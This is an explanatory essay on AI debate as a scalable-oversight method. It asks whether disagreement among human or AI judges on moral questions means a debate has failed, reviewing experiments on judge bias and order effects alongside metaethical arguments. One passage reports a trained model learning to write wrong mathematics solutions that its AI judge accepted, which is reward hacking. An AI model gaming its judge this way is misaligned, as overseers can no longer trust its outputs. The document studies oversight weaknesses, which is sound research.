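# Whether disagreement between judges shows that an AI debate on a moral question has failed

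## What is an AI debate, and in what ways can its verdicts differ?

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, decides which wins. Researchers developed debate for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people checking them. Someone who could not work out an answer alone may still be able to tell which side has the stronger argument after hearing both.

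Most tests of AI debate use questions in mathematics, programming or reading comprehension, where the experimenter knows the right answer and can count how often the judge picks it. For moral questions, researchers have no answer key, but they can still check whether two judges of the same debate pick the same winner, and whether one judge gives the same verdict when the arguments come in a different order. Whether differing verdicts mean that the debate has failed depends partly on what makes a moral answer right, and philosophers disagree about that.

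### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who were then at OpenAI, proposed a game between two AI debaters. Both see a question and each states an answer, and they may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a set limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements and names a winner, under an instruction such as to pick the agent "who said the most useful true thing". The reward is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each debater does best by raising its own chance of winning.

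Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The debate skips beaches, prices and nearly everything else about the two places, but Irving and colleagues argue that it can still be informative. The full reason for an answer is a tree of every point and counterpoint, which is far too large to show to anyone. Strong debaters choose their best available argument at each turn, so the one path they take through the tree is evidence of which answer the whole tree supports. In the same way, an amateur at the board game Go can learn something about two opening moves by watching strong players finish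 a single game.

All of this depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater who makes a false statement gives the opponent an easy win, so the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that could hold in some settings and fail in others. They support it with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge who can make only quick checks and sees a single unopposed answer can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If two perfect debaters argue before the same judge, the judge can settle problems in the much larger class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games.

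"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a judge that could not see the rest. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, and the dishonest one had to commit to its false answer in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

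Later results with language models are more mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with asking the judge directly, across nine tasks. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, but elsewhere its advantage was small or absent. Irving and colleagues had already conceded that a person could expect debate to work for telling cats from dogs but doubt it for complex moral questions, where people may hold on to a mistaken first sentiment.

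Developers can use a debate's verdict as a training signal. Training rewards whatever wins and makes it more likely next time, so over many debates the systems learn what persuades the judge. After training, a user can ask for an answer without running a debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model this way on mathematics problems, with one copy proposing a solution and another criticizing it. An AI judge voted eight times on each exchange, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes earned 0.75 and two earned 0.25. Without the critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding the critic kept the judge's verdicts tracking whether solutions were correct for much longer.

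Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate as a source of reward labels for code and logic puzzles. They left open whether their explanation of when debate helps also applies to subjects without checkable answers. One worry about using debate this way in ethics is that if the verdict depends on who judges or who speaks first, what the system learns will depend on that too.

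### Speaking in turn and speaking at once

In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's current argument before answering. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write their arguments for the round before reading each other's. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran both formats in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They explain that the sequential format is lopsided because the second speaker gets an extra chance to attack and a final argument that the opponent can't answer. Their AI judge did favor the second speaker.

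The format also limits how an experimenter can change the order of the arguments. Simultaneous arguments do not refer to anything from the same round, so the experimenter can swap them without changing the wording. In a sequential debate, the second argument is partly a reply to the first, so the exchange would not make sense if the reply were printed first. The experimenter has to hold a new debate with the other side opening, which changes the wording as well as the order. Irving and colleagues expected that speaking first or second might give a debater an advantage. Their proposed remedies included simultaneous statements and a pair of debates with the roles swapped, which the judge would weigh together.

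The format of a debate can affect moral verdicts even when there is no judge. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had AI models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the models answered in parallel, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in only 0.6% of disputes against one partner and 3.1% against another. When they answered in turn and could see earlier verdicts from the same round, GPT-4.1 was unusually likely to go along with them.

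### Moral questions have no answer key

Ground truth is an answer known independently of the debate, which can be used to check a verdict. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates about little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers had written each pair of competing claims so that one was true and the other false, so they could measure the judges' accuracy, which debate raised from 41.3% to 57.6%. The same group's 2025 experiments used moral dilemmas and contested matters of opinion. The researchers could count wins in those debates, but they couldn't measure accuracy without ground truth.

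A moral question may have a right answer that nobody can produce on demand. In practice, experimenters have nothing to check the verdict against, and the people they might ask to write an answer key disagree with each other, much as the judges do.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), a follow-up to the 2018 proposal, takes up this difficulty. Debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, so nobody can measure its success on them. Irving and Askell recommend starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know, but one of their proposed experiments doesn't require a known answer. Judges would hear a debate on whether to call back a job applicant, using résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. Nobody knows which applicants deserve a call, but most people would agree that the name should make no difference. A judge whose verdict changes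 with the name has therefore made a mistake, whatever the right answer is. At first sight, the order of the arguments seems irrelevant in the same way.

Irving and Askell expect that individuals and cultures would still disagree about which actions are good even in reflective equilibrium, an ideal in which someone answers after learning of every bias, with all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. They give no data for this, and philosophers have not settled the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), how much moral disagreement would survive ideal conditions is essentially an empirical question, and confident estimates may be premature. If Irving and Askell are right, a split between judges cannot by itself show that the debate procedure failed, because flawless judges would sometimes split too.

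Agreement between judges does not reliably show that a debate has succeeded either. Irving and Askell describe debate as amplifying whatever the judge brings to it. Debate can make a biased judge less biased if the judge is willing to adjust, since one debater has an incentive to expose the bias. But if the judge likes hearing the bias confirmed, both debaters have a reason to confirm it. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps when judges are above some threshold of ability and does harm when they are below it, though they say this is only intuition. If debate works this way, a panel of judges who share a prejudice could return the same bad verdict every time.

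The 2018 paper describes one test of failure that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. By the end of a debate, further argument should no longer change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues write that if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side, the method is not working, and that experimenters can check this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. The test applies to a single judge within a single debate, so a judge who keeps switching between yes and no over the last four statements fails it, while two judges who settle early on opposite answers both pass.

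### A doctor, a patient and a sister

In an invented case, a patient with a hereditary disease refuses to let the doctor tell the patient's sister, who may have it too. Two AI systems debate whether the doctor may tell her anyway. One argues yes, because the sister could get tested while there is still time to act on the result. The other argues no, because patients who cannot count on a doctor's silence will stop confiding in doctors. The systems submit their arguments at the same time, so experimenters can reverse the order of the arguments without changing the text.

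One hundred judges read it. A questionnaire taken beforehand sorts them into 50 who put confidentiality first and 50 who put preventing harm first. Their verdicts on whether the doctor may tell the sister are these:

| Priority on the questionnaire | No | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 45 | 5 |
| Preventing harm | 10 | 40 |
| All judges | 55 | 45 |

The judges then read the same arguments in reverse order, and 20 of the 100 change their verdict, a flip rate of 20%.

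The panel as a whole looks almost evenly divided, but sorting the judges by priority shows a clear pattern, since 85 of the 100 gave the verdict their questionnaire would lead one to expect. The 20 changes may not show in the totals. If ten judges switch from no to yes and ten from yes to no, the count is still 55 to 45, and only someone tracking each judge would notice.

### Four ways for verdicts to differ

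The 55 to 45 split is divergence across judges, meaning that different people read the same debate and reach different verdicts. The 20 changed verdicts look like an order effect, in which the same judge reaches a different verdict when only the order of the arguments changes.

A judge may also change a verdict when the text stays the same. An AI model can give different answers to identical text because its answers depend partly on chance, which is why Kenton, Janzer and colleagues averaged eight votes. People waver too. In the doctor case nobody read the same version twice, so we can't tell how many of the 20 would have changed their minds after simply rereading it.

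Verdicts can also differ between separate debates on the same question. The verdict in one debate about the sister might depend on whether the disease is treatable, and in another on what the doctor had promised the patient. If a single path between strong debaters is good evidence about the whole tree of arguments, the same judge should usually reach the same verdict in both debates. If the judge says yes after one and no after the other, that is some reason to think that the debaters missed an argument that mattered, or that the judge weighed one badly.

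Experiments often mix these sources of variation. In the simultaneous debates that Carro and colleagues ran in 2025, one AI judge read 12 debates on each dilemma, each in two orders, giving 24 verdicts per dilemma. On average it took the same side 84.5% of the time. The remaining 15.5% could come from the choice of arguments, the order, the skill of particular debaters or chance, and the average alone is not enough to separate them. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs explain much of the consistency. If so, the debate may have had little influence on a stable verdict.

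### Three views of what makes a verdict right

What these differences imply depends on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or values. If there is such a truth about the doctor's case, and two judges give opposite answers to the same question, at most one of them is right.

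Humean constructivism, a view developed by the philosopher Sharon Street, holds that a person has reason to do whatever follows from their own evaluative standpoint, which is all of their values and judgments about what there is reason to do. On this view, two doctors with different values could have reason to act differently toward the same sister.

Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a moral standard, and that more than one standard can be correct. On this view, opposite verdicts on the doctor can both be true if each is true relative to a different standard.

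Experiments on AI debate have barely addressed these philosophical questions. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, calls the discussion of AI within metaethics relatively underdeveloped. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) uses AI debaters and an AI judge on questions where people disagree, but it measures whether the models stay neutral. The closest thing to a test is a proposal in an online essay, *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, which reports no experiment. It sets aside whether there is a real truth about morality and focuses on what can be observed. One of its hypotheses is that some series of arguments would persuade everyone to adopt the same moral views. A non-exhaustive search found no published work that checks debate verdicts against the predictions of realism, constructivism or relativism. The connection drawn here between the philosophy and the experiments is therefore original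 reasoning that no study yet supports.

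## How much do verdicts on the same debate differ from judge to judge?

Most experiments that compare judges of AI debates use factual questions. When two judges disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, but two judges of the doctor case might disagree because they care about different things. The factual experiments therefore measure how strongly a judge's earlier beliefs affect the verdict, and whether hearing both sides weakens that effect, but not how far values divide people.

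Researchers had already asked this about debates between people: Esin Durmus and Claire Cardie studied the role of prior beliefs in persuasion in 2018.

### Judges who disagreed about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) selected 68 judges who disagreed from the start. Half had mainstream scientific views on COVID-19 and half had skeptical ones, and all came from a pool of 650 people. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. For each claim, a judge first said whether it was true and how confident they were. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, during which the judge could question them. Afterward, the judge answered again. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single copy argued for one side, which was right about half the time.

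Over 448 debates, the accuracy of judges with mainstream views rose from 64.2% to 71.1%, and that of skeptical judges rose from 62.0% to 69.0%. Consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to about 56% but raised the skeptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. The paper's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics, are the differences between accuracy after debate and accuracy after consultancy, not improvements on the judges' first answers. The difference for skeptics was small enough to be due to chance.

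Most judges kept their first answer. Mainstream judges switched in 24.1% of debates and skeptics in 28.2%, and more switches were toward the right answer than away from it. Rahman and colleagues also scored judges' confidence, counting it as positive when the answer was right and negative when it was wrong. Debate raised this score by 15.3 points for mainstream judges and 14.6 for skeptics, while consultancy lowered it by 12.6 points for mainstream judges.

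The two groups were 2.2 points apart in accuracy before the debates and 2.1 points apart afterwards. Debate helped both about equally, but the gap was already small because people's general views of the pandemic poorly predicted whether they would judge a particular claim correctly. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar verdicts, because the groups could have disagreed on as many as 60% of the claims if they had made their mistakes on different ones. Judges could also question the debaters, so two people judging the same claim did not necessarily read the same debate.

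Rahman and colleagues then had GPT-4o play the human judges, using personas that listed each judge's age, gender, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

The personas made GPT-4o more accurate but did not bring its verdicts closer to those of the people it was imitating. Its verdict matched the human's in 66.1% of cases with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree 58% of the time, so a match in about two-thirds of cases is weak evidence that GPT-4o judges debates the way the human does. This is a reason to be wary of replacing a divided human panel with AI personas.

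### True and false beliefs about little-known science

Carro and colleagues found a much wider gap in their 2026 study, where they sorted people by a belief that bore directly on the claim under debate. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have built supersonic aircraft or that they have not. Each person then judged only one debate on a narrower claim, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded research and then lost interest. Someone who thinks that no such aircraft ever flew will naturally lean toward the second answer.

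Of the 92 people in the main debate condition, 47 held the true general belief and 45 the false one. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with the true belief and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the false one, so the gap shrank from 42 points to 26. The improvement across all 92 people was statistically significant, but the changes within each group were not. The group that started at 20.0% also had more room to improve.

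By the same figures, people's answers on the specific claim matched their prior general belief 71% of the time before the debate and 63% of the time after it. Random guessing would match 50% of the time.

Carro and colleagues chose AI judges that were weaker than the debaters, which were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The commercial models among these judges gave the right answer 85% to 93% of the time before any debate. To create disagreement, the researchers wrote either a true or a false general belief into each model's instructions. The table compares these AI judges with the people in both studies.

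| Judges | Correct before and after debate, true or mainstream belief | Correct before and after debate, false or skeptical belief | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 2 points | 2 points |
| People, science claims (Carro and colleagues) | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 42 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science claims | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 78 | 85 |
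| GPT-5.2, science claims | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 70 | 94 |
| GPT-4o, science claims | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 72 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, science claims | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 93 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, science claims | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 93 | 80 |

Two copies of GPT-5.2 with opposite instructions disagreed more after reading the same debates than before. The gap between the copies of Claude Sonnet 4 also widened, but by less. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap narrowed by much.

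The models were instructed to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have been weighing one instruction against the other instead of changing or keeping a belief. The results therefore don't show that these models are more stubborn than people. The human participants held their false beliefs sincerely, and for them debate did narrow the gap. But that finding comes from one experiment with 92 people, on topics most of them had probably never thought much about.

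### Panels of three and seven

If judges' beliefs influence their verdicts, a panel's verdict will depend on who sits on it. Carro and colleagues tested this with panels of three or seven AI judges, in which a majority of one held either the true general belief or the false one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted, the panel was right 95.5% of the time with a true-belief majority and 12.1% with a false-belief majority. With seven judges, the figures were 91.9% and 20.7%. Changing one judge's belief was enough to reverse most verdicts, and the larger panels were not significantly more accurate.

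The researchers sorted individual human verdicts on the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact. Under majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and giving more weight to confident judges brought it to 65.3%. The makeup of the group also mattered, though less than for the AI panels. In the unweighted vote, groups with a true-belief majority were right 83.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for groups with a false-belief majority.

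Some judges also discussed the debate with each other before giving a final answer. Discussion barely changed human judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. AI judges tended to join the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were outvoted after the debate switched sides 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, outvoted judges switched 53.8% of the time, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

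Judges gave in to this pressure even when they were right. When no consensus was required, outvoted judges with the true general belief abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while outvoted judges with the false belief switched to the correct answer 17.7% of the time. Panels that mixed different models and personas showed the opposite pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of the seven-judge mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Agreement reached through discussion is therefore poor evidence that the debate convinced the judges, at least when the judges are copies of one model.

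The study also directly measured how often two judges of the same debate agree. In some rooms, one person deliberated with two AI judges whose instructions contained opposite beliefs. The two AI judges gave the same answer in 36.0% of these rooms before the debate and in 33.7% after the debate and discussion.

### The same arguments in reverse order

Carro and colleagues showed each debate to the AI judges twice, once with the argument for the true statement first and once with it second. The order strongly affected the verdicts of small open-source models. With no belief written into its instructions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma-3-4B dropped from 67.7% to 27.3%. Each model therefore gave a different verdict on at least 40% of the debates when the order changed. The real share could be higher, since any verdicts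 that changed from wrong to right would have offset some that changed from right to wrong.

The order of the two sides even determined whether a debate made judges more or less accurate. Copies of Gemma whose instructions included a true general belief were right 77.0% of the time before reading a debate. After reading one, they were right 94.8% of the time when the true side came first and 29.3% of the time when it came second.

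Order had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy. With a true belief in its instructions, it was right 90.9% of the time in one order and 96.0% in the other. With a false belief, it was right 7.1% and 9.1% of the time. Both differences could be due to chance. These are averages, though, so individual verdicts may still have changed, as they did in the doctor case.

The small models favored whichever side came first, while the AI judge in the group's 2025 sequential debates favored the second speaker, so an experimenter can't correct for order by subtracting a single bias. An order effect can also look like a difference of opinion between judges if half of a panel reads the arguments in one order and half in the other.

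### Judges who trust the AI

A judge may also arrive with a belief about the AI itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a chatbot was correct most of the time but not always. In their first study, 192 people answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The chatbot's own answer was right on three of the four. Everyone could question the chatbot freely, and half the participants first read arguments it had written for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

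Participants were right 55% of the time before consulting the chatbot and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying its answers. Those who had read both arguments reached 73%, and the others reached 69%. The arguments showed no significant overall benefit.

Reading both sides made people less deferential to the chatbot. On average, those who read both sides multiplied their odds on the chatbot's answer by about three, while the other group multiplied theirs by about five. Those who read both sides were also more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance.

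In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. All of them saw the AI's answer, and half also got AI-written suggestions about what to look up. The two groups scored 73% and 74%. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after researching, even when those answers were wrong.

This suggests that judges of a moral debate could agree for a bad reason. If they can all guess which answer the AI prefers, and all assume it knows best, their verdicts may match regardless of how good the arguments are.

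### What happens with moral questions

Carro and colleagues name only one debate experiment on subjective questions, their own earlier study from 2025, which used a single AI judge. In it, they recommended using several AI models or human judges and measuring the judges' beliefs beforehand.

Two other experiments come close to answering this question. *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, the study of whether models stay neutral, included 143 moral dilemmas. Across its full set of questions, the AI judges tended to keep their initial stance whichever models were debating. That fits the idea that prior beliefs drive verdicts, but the study was not designed to compare judges of the same debate. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tried a jury of several AI judges on 60 debates, though not specifically moral ones. The researchers chose not to rely on the jury's verdicts, partly because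 they had no ground truth to check them against.

Other studies let AI models argue about moral dilemmas with no separate judge. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, used 131 everyday relationship conflicts on which human raters had split evenly. They gave four AI models personas that varied in age, gender, country, class, politics and personality, and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how much blame the narrator deserved. Politics and personality affected the ratings most. Left-wing libertarian personas blamed the narrator least, and right-wing authoritarian personas the most.

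For GPT-4o, though, every group of personas leaned toward blaming the narrator on average, and so did the model with no persona. The personas changed how much blame the model gave more than whom it blamed. A panel made up of one model given many personas might therefore look much more united than the people it is supposed to represent. When personas with opposing views debated each other, authoritarian ones reached agreement less often than libertarian ones.

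Sachdeva and van Nuenen give the clearest figures on how far different models disagree before and after arguing. From more than 3,000 Reddit disputes, they used the 1,000 that had divided commenters most. Each model chose among five verdicts, such as blaming the writer, everyone or no one. Answering independently, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 66.1% of disputes, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 53.6%, and Claude and Gemini on 53.0%. After up to four rounds of simultaneous exchange, the share still without agreement was 9.4% for GPT-4.1 and Claude, 17.4% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, and 11.5% for Claude and Gemini.

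Arguing brought the models' moral verdicts much closer together, and there is some sign that their reasons converged too. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another AI model label the values behind each explanation. The overlap in values grew by 30% to 60% in pairs that started out disagreeing and then reached a common verdict, compared with 6% to 17% in pairs that never agreed.

But some of the agreement looks more like deference than persuasion. In debates where the models took turns, Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time if Claude went first, but only about 40% if GPT-4.1 did. The models were also arguing for their own verdicts. A judge who takes no part in the debate has no position to defend and nobody to please, and might behave quite differently.

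None of these experiments measures how often two people who read the same moral debate reach different verdicts, or how well their values predict which side they take. In the invented doctor case, a questionnaire about values predicted 85 of 100 verdicts. The closest real figure for human judges comes from the science debates of Carro and colleagues, where verdicts matched the judges' general beliefs 63% of the time. People may be less willing to give up their values than their beliefs about supersonic aircraft.

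## Does moral realism predict that judges will agree?

A moral realist thinks that whether the doctor may tell the sister has an answer that doesn't depend on what the judges value. It is tempting to infer that good judges who hear a good debate will end up on the same side, so that a panel split 55 to 45 counts against either the debate or realism. But realism alone implies nothing about how judges vote. The argument from realism to agreement needs four premises:

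1. The question has one right answer, which is the same for everyone.
2. The debate reliably leads judges to the right answer.
3. All the judges are answering the same question.
4. The right answer is determinate, so it is definitely yes or definitely no.

If all four premises are true, judges will agree on most verdicts. For example, two judges who are each right 95% of the time can disagree at most 10% of the time. If judges disagree often, at least one premise must be false, but the disagreement doesn't show which one.

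If the doctor case has no single answer for everyone, realism is wrong about this case, but the debate may still have worked by helping each judge find the answer that fits their own values or standards. If there is one answer but the debate doesn't reliably lead to it, realism isn't refuted, but the debate has failed, perhaps because a debater overlooked the best argument or some judges weighed it badly.

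Judges may also understand the question differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of polygamy, which some societies accept and others condemn. If each society is judging only whether polygamy is acceptable under its own conditions, their judgments are compatible. In the doctor case, one judge might be asking what the medical profession's rules allow, and another what would be right if there were no rules. An experimenter could check for this by having judges restate the question in their own words, and fix it by rewording the question.

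Rewording won't help if people from different societies use words like "right" for different things. Richard Boyd, a realist, held that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants use "right" much as we do, but a property to do with duties regulates their use, and one to do with happiness regulates ours. Boyd's theory implies that the two groups use "right" to refer to different properties and so aren't really disagreeing about what is right, yet they seem to be.

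In *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, Dogramaci (2021) defends realism but doubts that this impression of disagreement is reliable when communities are very far apart. He finds it obvious that he disagrees with his colleagues and his congressman, but not obvious that ancient Egyptians and Aztecs disagreed about whether human sacrifice was "permissible". On this view, judges from one society are probably answering the same question, but judges from very different societies might not be.

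Finally, the question may have no definite answer, in which case judges who have to name a winner may name different ones.

A realist can accept any amount of disagreement by denying that the debate is reliable, but denying that any method of moral inquiry is reliable would be harder to defend. The philosopher David Wiggins stated the usual expectation: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence." A realist who rejects this may be left with moral facts that nobody can know, which Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, calls a very small comfort. Most realists therefore argue that present circumstances are unfavorable, and they need to explain why.

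### Cognitive Command

Wright (1995) argues in *Truth in Ethics* that a realist who thinks moral judgment records independent facts, much as a camera records a scene, must hold that every moral disagreement involves a defect, either in how someone reached their view or in the person who holds it. If two photographs of the same scene conflict, one of the cameras was faulty or someone misused it.

In his 1992 book *Truth and Objectivity*, Wright gave the name Cognitive Command to the condition that, in a domain fit for realism, every disagreement must involve some cognitive shortcoming, such as missing evidence, faulty logic, inattention or bias. According to Davis's *An Alternative to Relativism*, Wright allowed exceptions for vagueness, either in the disputed statement or in the standards for accepting it, and for differences in how much evidence people require.

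Cognitive Command restricts the causes of disagreement, so a subject could be full of disagreement and still meet the condition, as long as each disagreement involves a mistake by someone. If two judges of the doctor case give opposite verdicts, a realist who accepts the condition has to say that at least one of them missed something or reasoned badly, unless the question is vague.

Wright doubts that ethics meets this condition. He agrees that confusion, ignorance and prejudice cause many moral disagreements, but the realist has to show that these or similar faults cause all of them. Disputes about sexual morality, individual freedom, the status of animals and mercy killing seem to him to need no such explanation.

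He adds a further test: if moral facts are independent of what people think, they should help to explain things other than moral beliefs. Ice on a pond explains why people believe the pond is frozen, why the goldfish gather at the bottom, and why someone slips on the surface. An obligation seems to have no effects like the last two unless somebody recognizes it.

Wright therefore thinks the odds favor the antirealist, though he still holds that moral claims can be true. He suggests that a moral claim may be true if someone could justify it and no further information or reflection would undo that justification. He calls this superassertibility. He compares morality to comedy, where it makes no sense to suppose that something is funny in a way no human could ever appreciate.

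Irving and colleagues proposed testing a debate by checking whether further argument still changes the judge's mind, which is a rough, small-scale version of the same idea. Wright leaves open whether moral thinking would gradually converge as people refined it or remain local to a culture or period, so an antirealist may expect judges to converge too.

### Realists who expect agreement

Many moral realists expect moral views to converge, as Hassan's critical survey, *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (2019), shows. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that moral argument had helped end disputes that once looked hopeless, such as the one over slavery, and inferred that fully rational people would also come to agree about today's disputes. David Brink treated informed, reflective changes of mind as evidence of moral progress, though not as proof. More recently, Michael Huemer pointed to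 a long movement toward liberal views on war, torture, slavery and women's suffrage, and argued that the best explanation is that those views are correct.

Boyd's theory of reference gives another reason to expect convergence, because it implies that what people say using a moral word tends to become roughly true over time. Derek Parfit also hoped for convergence. He observed that people have pursued ethics independently of religion for only a short time, and thought it too early to draw antirealist conclusions from the remaining disagreement.

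These realists still have to explain why people disagree now. They propose causes that an experimenter could try to remove from a debate to see whether disagreement falls.

People often disagree about moral questions because they disagree about non-moral facts. For example, people who disagree about the death penalty often disagree about its effects. In the doctor case, judges may disagree about how many patients would stop confiding in doctors. In the invented results, 90% of one group of judges said no, compared with 20% of the other. To test whether beliefs about the facts cause this 70-point gap, an experimenter could give half the judges the original question and the other half a version that states how many patients would stop confiding in doctors and how much early testing would help the sister. If those beliefs do cause the gap, it should shrink among judges who read the version with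 the facts filled in.

Enoch finds it overwhelmingly unlikely that all moral disagreement would disappear if people got their facts right. His example, which he admits is close to caricature, is that nobody should expect a Nazi to join the human rights community after a lesson on the physiology of pain.

Enoch puts more weight on self-interest as an explanation of moral disagreement. Peter Singer and Peter Unger have argued that people in rich countries should give nearly all their money to famine relief. If they are right, almost everyone who disagrees has a strong motive not to see it, since accepting the argument means giving up most of their belongings or thinking of themselves as terrible people. Self-interest could also explain why mathematicians agree more than moralists do, since accepting a theorem rarely requires people to change how they live. Enoch adds that it would be surprising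 to find people taking sides against their own interests, for example if the American South had opposed slavery and the North had defended it.

To test this, an experimenter could hold a debate about how to divide a real bonus between two teams that did different amounts of work under different conditions. A lottery would assign each judge to one of the teams or to neither. If self-interest drives the disagreement, judges on neither team should agree with each other more than judges on opposing teams do. An antirealist could also accept this result. Enoch points out that interests might shape moral truths as well as moral beliefs, so he uses the self-interest explanation only to defend realism from an objection.

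Judges may also disagree because of prejudice or lack of imagination. Irving and Askell proposed a debate over job applicants in which only the name on the résumé changes, which would test for prejudice. To test for lack of imagination, half the judges in the doctor case could first write a paragraph from the patient's point of view and another from the sister's. If some judges side with one of the two only because they fail to picture the other's situation, this exercise should bring the verdicts closer together.

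Brink stressed a lack of systematic reflection, in which people compare their general principles with their judgments about particular cases and revise both until they fit together. Judges could spend several weeks on a dozen cases about medical confidentiality, writing down the principle behind each verdict and reconsidering any that clashed. A comparison group would reread the doctor debate on the same days. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, existing descriptions of this method are vague, so it may be hard to tell whether anyone has applied it competently. The experimenter would need to decide in advance what counts as enough reflection, because otherwise a realist could respond to any remaining disagreement by asking for more.

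Parfit's explanation, that disagreement comes from the immaturity of ethics, is the hardest to test because it concerns the history of a whole field. The closest substitute might be to compare debates between weaker AI systems with debates between stronger ones. If Parfit is right, and the stronger systems find arguments that philosophers would otherwise need decades to develop, judges should agree more about the stronger systems' debates.

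### Insults, cattle thieves and an angry mob

John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argue that some moral disagreements would survive all of this. Their best-known example comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who asked in 1996 why certain kinds of violence are more common among non-Hispanic white people in the American South than in the North. Cohen and Nisbett argued that the South has a "culture of honor", which permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Many early settlers in the South descended from herders in places such as Scotland, and a herder with a reputation for violent revenge was less likely to lose cattle to thieves.

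Doris and his coauthors think that this disagreement might persist under ideal conditions. Southerners don't seem to be missing any fact about insults that Northerners know, and no other obvious distortion explains the difference. In 1954, the philosopher Richard Brandt reached a similar conclusion about the Hopi, whose basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways he thought non-moral beliefs could not explain.

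Doris and his coauthors present their conclusion as tentative. The main reply, which draws on Brink's point about reflection, is that Cohen and Nisbett's evidence doesn't show that the disagreement would survive if people on both sides examined their views systematically. The history of herding explains how an attitude arose, but people often give up inherited attitudes. To help test whether the disagreement would last, Northern and Southern judges could say whether a man may hit someone who has insulted him, read a debate about it and answer again. If the gap between the regions stayed the same through repeated debates and careful reflection, the case for a lasting disagreement would be much stronger.

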